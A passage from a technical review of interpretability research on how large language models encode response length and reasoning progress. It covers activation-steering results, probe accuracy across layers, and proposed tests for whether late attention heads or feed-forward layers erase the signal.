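Early interventions sometimes work. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2 models summarise sentences. They found the coordinates of the second layer's attention output that best predicted how many tokens the model had written so far, and multiplied them by factors between −10 and 10. Negative factors tended to make summaries longer, and positive ones shorter. In one example from Llama-2-13B, the normal summary had 7 words, a factor of −10 produced 19, and a factor of 10 produced 6.

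This study does include a control, in which scaling the coordinates least related to position had almost no effect on length. The control would be stronger if the researchers had matched the size of the change, because multiplying a coordinate that is usually close to zero does little, whatever it encodes. The method failed in newer models that use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values between attention heads, unless the researchers first fine-tuned the models on summarisation.

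Moon and colleagues' probes also predicted position less accurately after the last layer than after the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, the R² for position fell from 0.98 to about 0.83. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.95 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the prompt. The probes were small neural networks, which can read simple nonlinear codes, so a change to such a code is unlikely to explain the drop. A loss of position information could therefore account for part of a late fall in progress scores, although these figures come from short summaries and do not include the middle layers.

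### Steering after the last attention step

Eisenstadt and colleagues steered at the end of the network by adding their progress direction to the final hidden state. They hoped that shifting the signal toward "further along" would make the model finish its reasoning sooner. When the prompt asked for concise answers, steering at a strength of 100 cut the average length for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K from about 500 tokens to under 350.

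Steering has a less consistent effect on how many answers the models finished. The table compares unsteered models with models steered at a strength of 100, all using the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Problems | Token limit | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | Math500 | 512 | 28 → 94 | 36 → 100 |
| Qwen-32B | Math500 | 2,048 | 245 → 268 | 278 → 284 |
| Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 1,024 | 296 → 298 | 285 → 285 |
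| Llama-8B | Math500 | 512 | 11 → 41 | 6 → 26 |
| Llama-8B | Math500 | 2,048 | 273 → 273 | 112 → 102 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 1,024 | 247 → 223 | 40 → 38 |

(The number correct can exceed the number finished because a model sometimes gives its answer before the limit cuts it off.)

Steering helps most when the token limit is tight. With a looser limit, Llama-8B finishes fewer GSM8K answers than it does without steering. With the concise prompt, steering also lowers the number of answers finished within 1,024 tokens, from 273 to 211, even though many more finish within 256. If the average of under 350 tokens covers only completed answers, it may have fallen partly because some long answers were no longer counted.

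Eisenstadt and colleagues interpret the shorter reasoning as a sign that the model uses its progress estimate to control length. The position of the push makes that hard to establish. Only the output step follows, and it multiplies the state by the output matrix U:

U(h + αw) = Uh + αUw

Apart from the rescaling before this step, steering gives each vocabulary token its own fixed bonus or penalty every time. It might make the end-of-reasoning marker more likely and "Wait" less likely, which would shorten the reasoning even if the model had no progress estimate. The researchers compared steering with a concise prompt and with choosing the shortest of five answers, but neither comparison tests whether the progress direction is special. Steering along a random direction would test this, as would adding a fixed bonus to the end-of-reasoning marker alone.

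### Why steering and reading can disagree

Steering can work best at a different layer from the one where a probe reads best, because a probe's accuracy depends on the other content along the direction, while the effect of steering depends on what the remaining layers do with the change. In the worked example of crowding, adding g to the coordinate p + e cuts a probe's R² from 0.80 to 0.44 if there is no copy of g. But a push of 1 still raises the coordinate by 1, and any later component that reads the coordinate receives the full change.

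Results for Llama models fit this distinction, although they come from different experiments. Shahout and colleagues predicted remaining length best from layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has the same number of layers as Llama-3.1-8B. Merzouk and colleagues got their steadiest steering at layer 24, but did not publish a layer profile for the model they steered, so there is no direct comparison of the two measures within one model.

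Successful steering at layer 24 is therefore weak evidence against the signal being lost in late layers. Layer 24 is also at 75% depth, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured the fall later, at 86%.

Researchers could better test whether later layers remove the signal by tracking the push itself. They could add a vector at a middle layer, run the same text with and without it, and subtract one set of late states from the other. If later layers cancel signals in that direction, less than the full push will remain. If they only add unrelated content, that content will be mostly the same in both runs, and the subtraction will remove it. The robot experiment could not show this because each layer's probe read a different direction. The layers may treat an artificial push differently from a natural progress signal, so researchers would also need to examine what the layers write without a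 push.

### Testing single components for erasure

Researchers can project the late updates onto the progress direction one component at a time, instead of all together, to find which attention heads or feed-forward networks cancel the signal, if any do:

1. Find the direction u along which middle-layer states change as responses progress. The difference between average states near the end and near the beginning is a safer choice than a probe's weights, some of which may only subtract noise.
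2. Run the model on finished responses and project the output of each late component onto u at every token.
3. Regress those projections on the progress label.
4. Remove the component, retrain the late-layer probe and compare its score.

The regression has the form

projection = intercept + slope × progress + remainder

As with the combined updates, a negative slope points to cancellation, and a slope of zero with a large remainder points to crowding. Because the residual stream is a sum, the slopes of all the components between two layers add up to the total change in the signal along u. This sum is useful if many heads each cancel a small part of the signal.

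The table applies the test to the worked example, where the middle-layer coordinate is p + e. Progress is in units of its standard deviation, and the table assumes that the late state has no other copy of p or e.

| What the component writes | Slope | Variance of remainder | R² with component | R² after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9p | −0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| −0.9(p + e) | −0.9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
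| g, no copy elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| g, clean copy elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only a negative slope together with a recovery indicates that the component erased readable progress information. The first two rows have the same negative slope, but in the second the component shrinks signal and noise together, so a probe can read progress just as well. Removing the component raises the score in both the first and third rows, so a recovery alone doesn't distinguish erasure from crowding.

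Researchers can remove a component in two ways. They can subtract its output from the stored late state, which isolates its direct contribution. Or they can replace its output with an average and rerun the later layers, which includes its indirect effects but may make those layers behave abnormally. Using finished responses for either method keeps the text and labels the same.

The idea that components clear information from the residual stream goes back to Elhage and colleagues in 2021. They reasoned that space in the stream should be scarce because a transformer has far more neurons and attention outputs than the stream has dimensions. Some components might therefore free space by deleting what earlier ones wrote, a role they called memory management.

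Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in a four-layer model with 512-dimensional states. They measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later state a with the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means all of the output remains along that direction, and 0 means none of it does. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output.

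The researchers then tested whether those six heads were responding to the first head. They subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads copy information from, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention step rose from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads had therefore been reading the first head's output and writing its negative, which is erasure in the strict sense.

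This shows that a transformer can learn to erase what a head has written, but the evidence comes from one head in one very small model. The test is also harder to apply to a progress signal, which probably has many sources and whose direction researchers can only estimate. Janiak and colleagues knew exactly which vector the first head had written on each text. An error in the estimated direction would make real cancellation look weaker.

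No study appears to have applied such a test to progress or response length. The closest work is in the second half of *ThinkEdit*. Sun and colleagues projected the average output of every attention head onto the direction for short reasoning, and the heads with the largest values were mostly in the middle layers. They then edited the top 2% of heads so that those heads could no longer write along that direction. After the edit, the shortest 5% of the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K answers averaged 95 tokens, up from 77.

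The edit shows that a few components can influence length through a known direction. But Sun and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the reasoning tokens in short responses, which removes any change over the course of a response. They also looked for heads that promote short reasoning, not for late heads that cancel a signal from earlier layers. To test for erasure, researchers could keep the projections for each token, regress them on progress, and extend the analysis to the feed-forward networks in the late layers.
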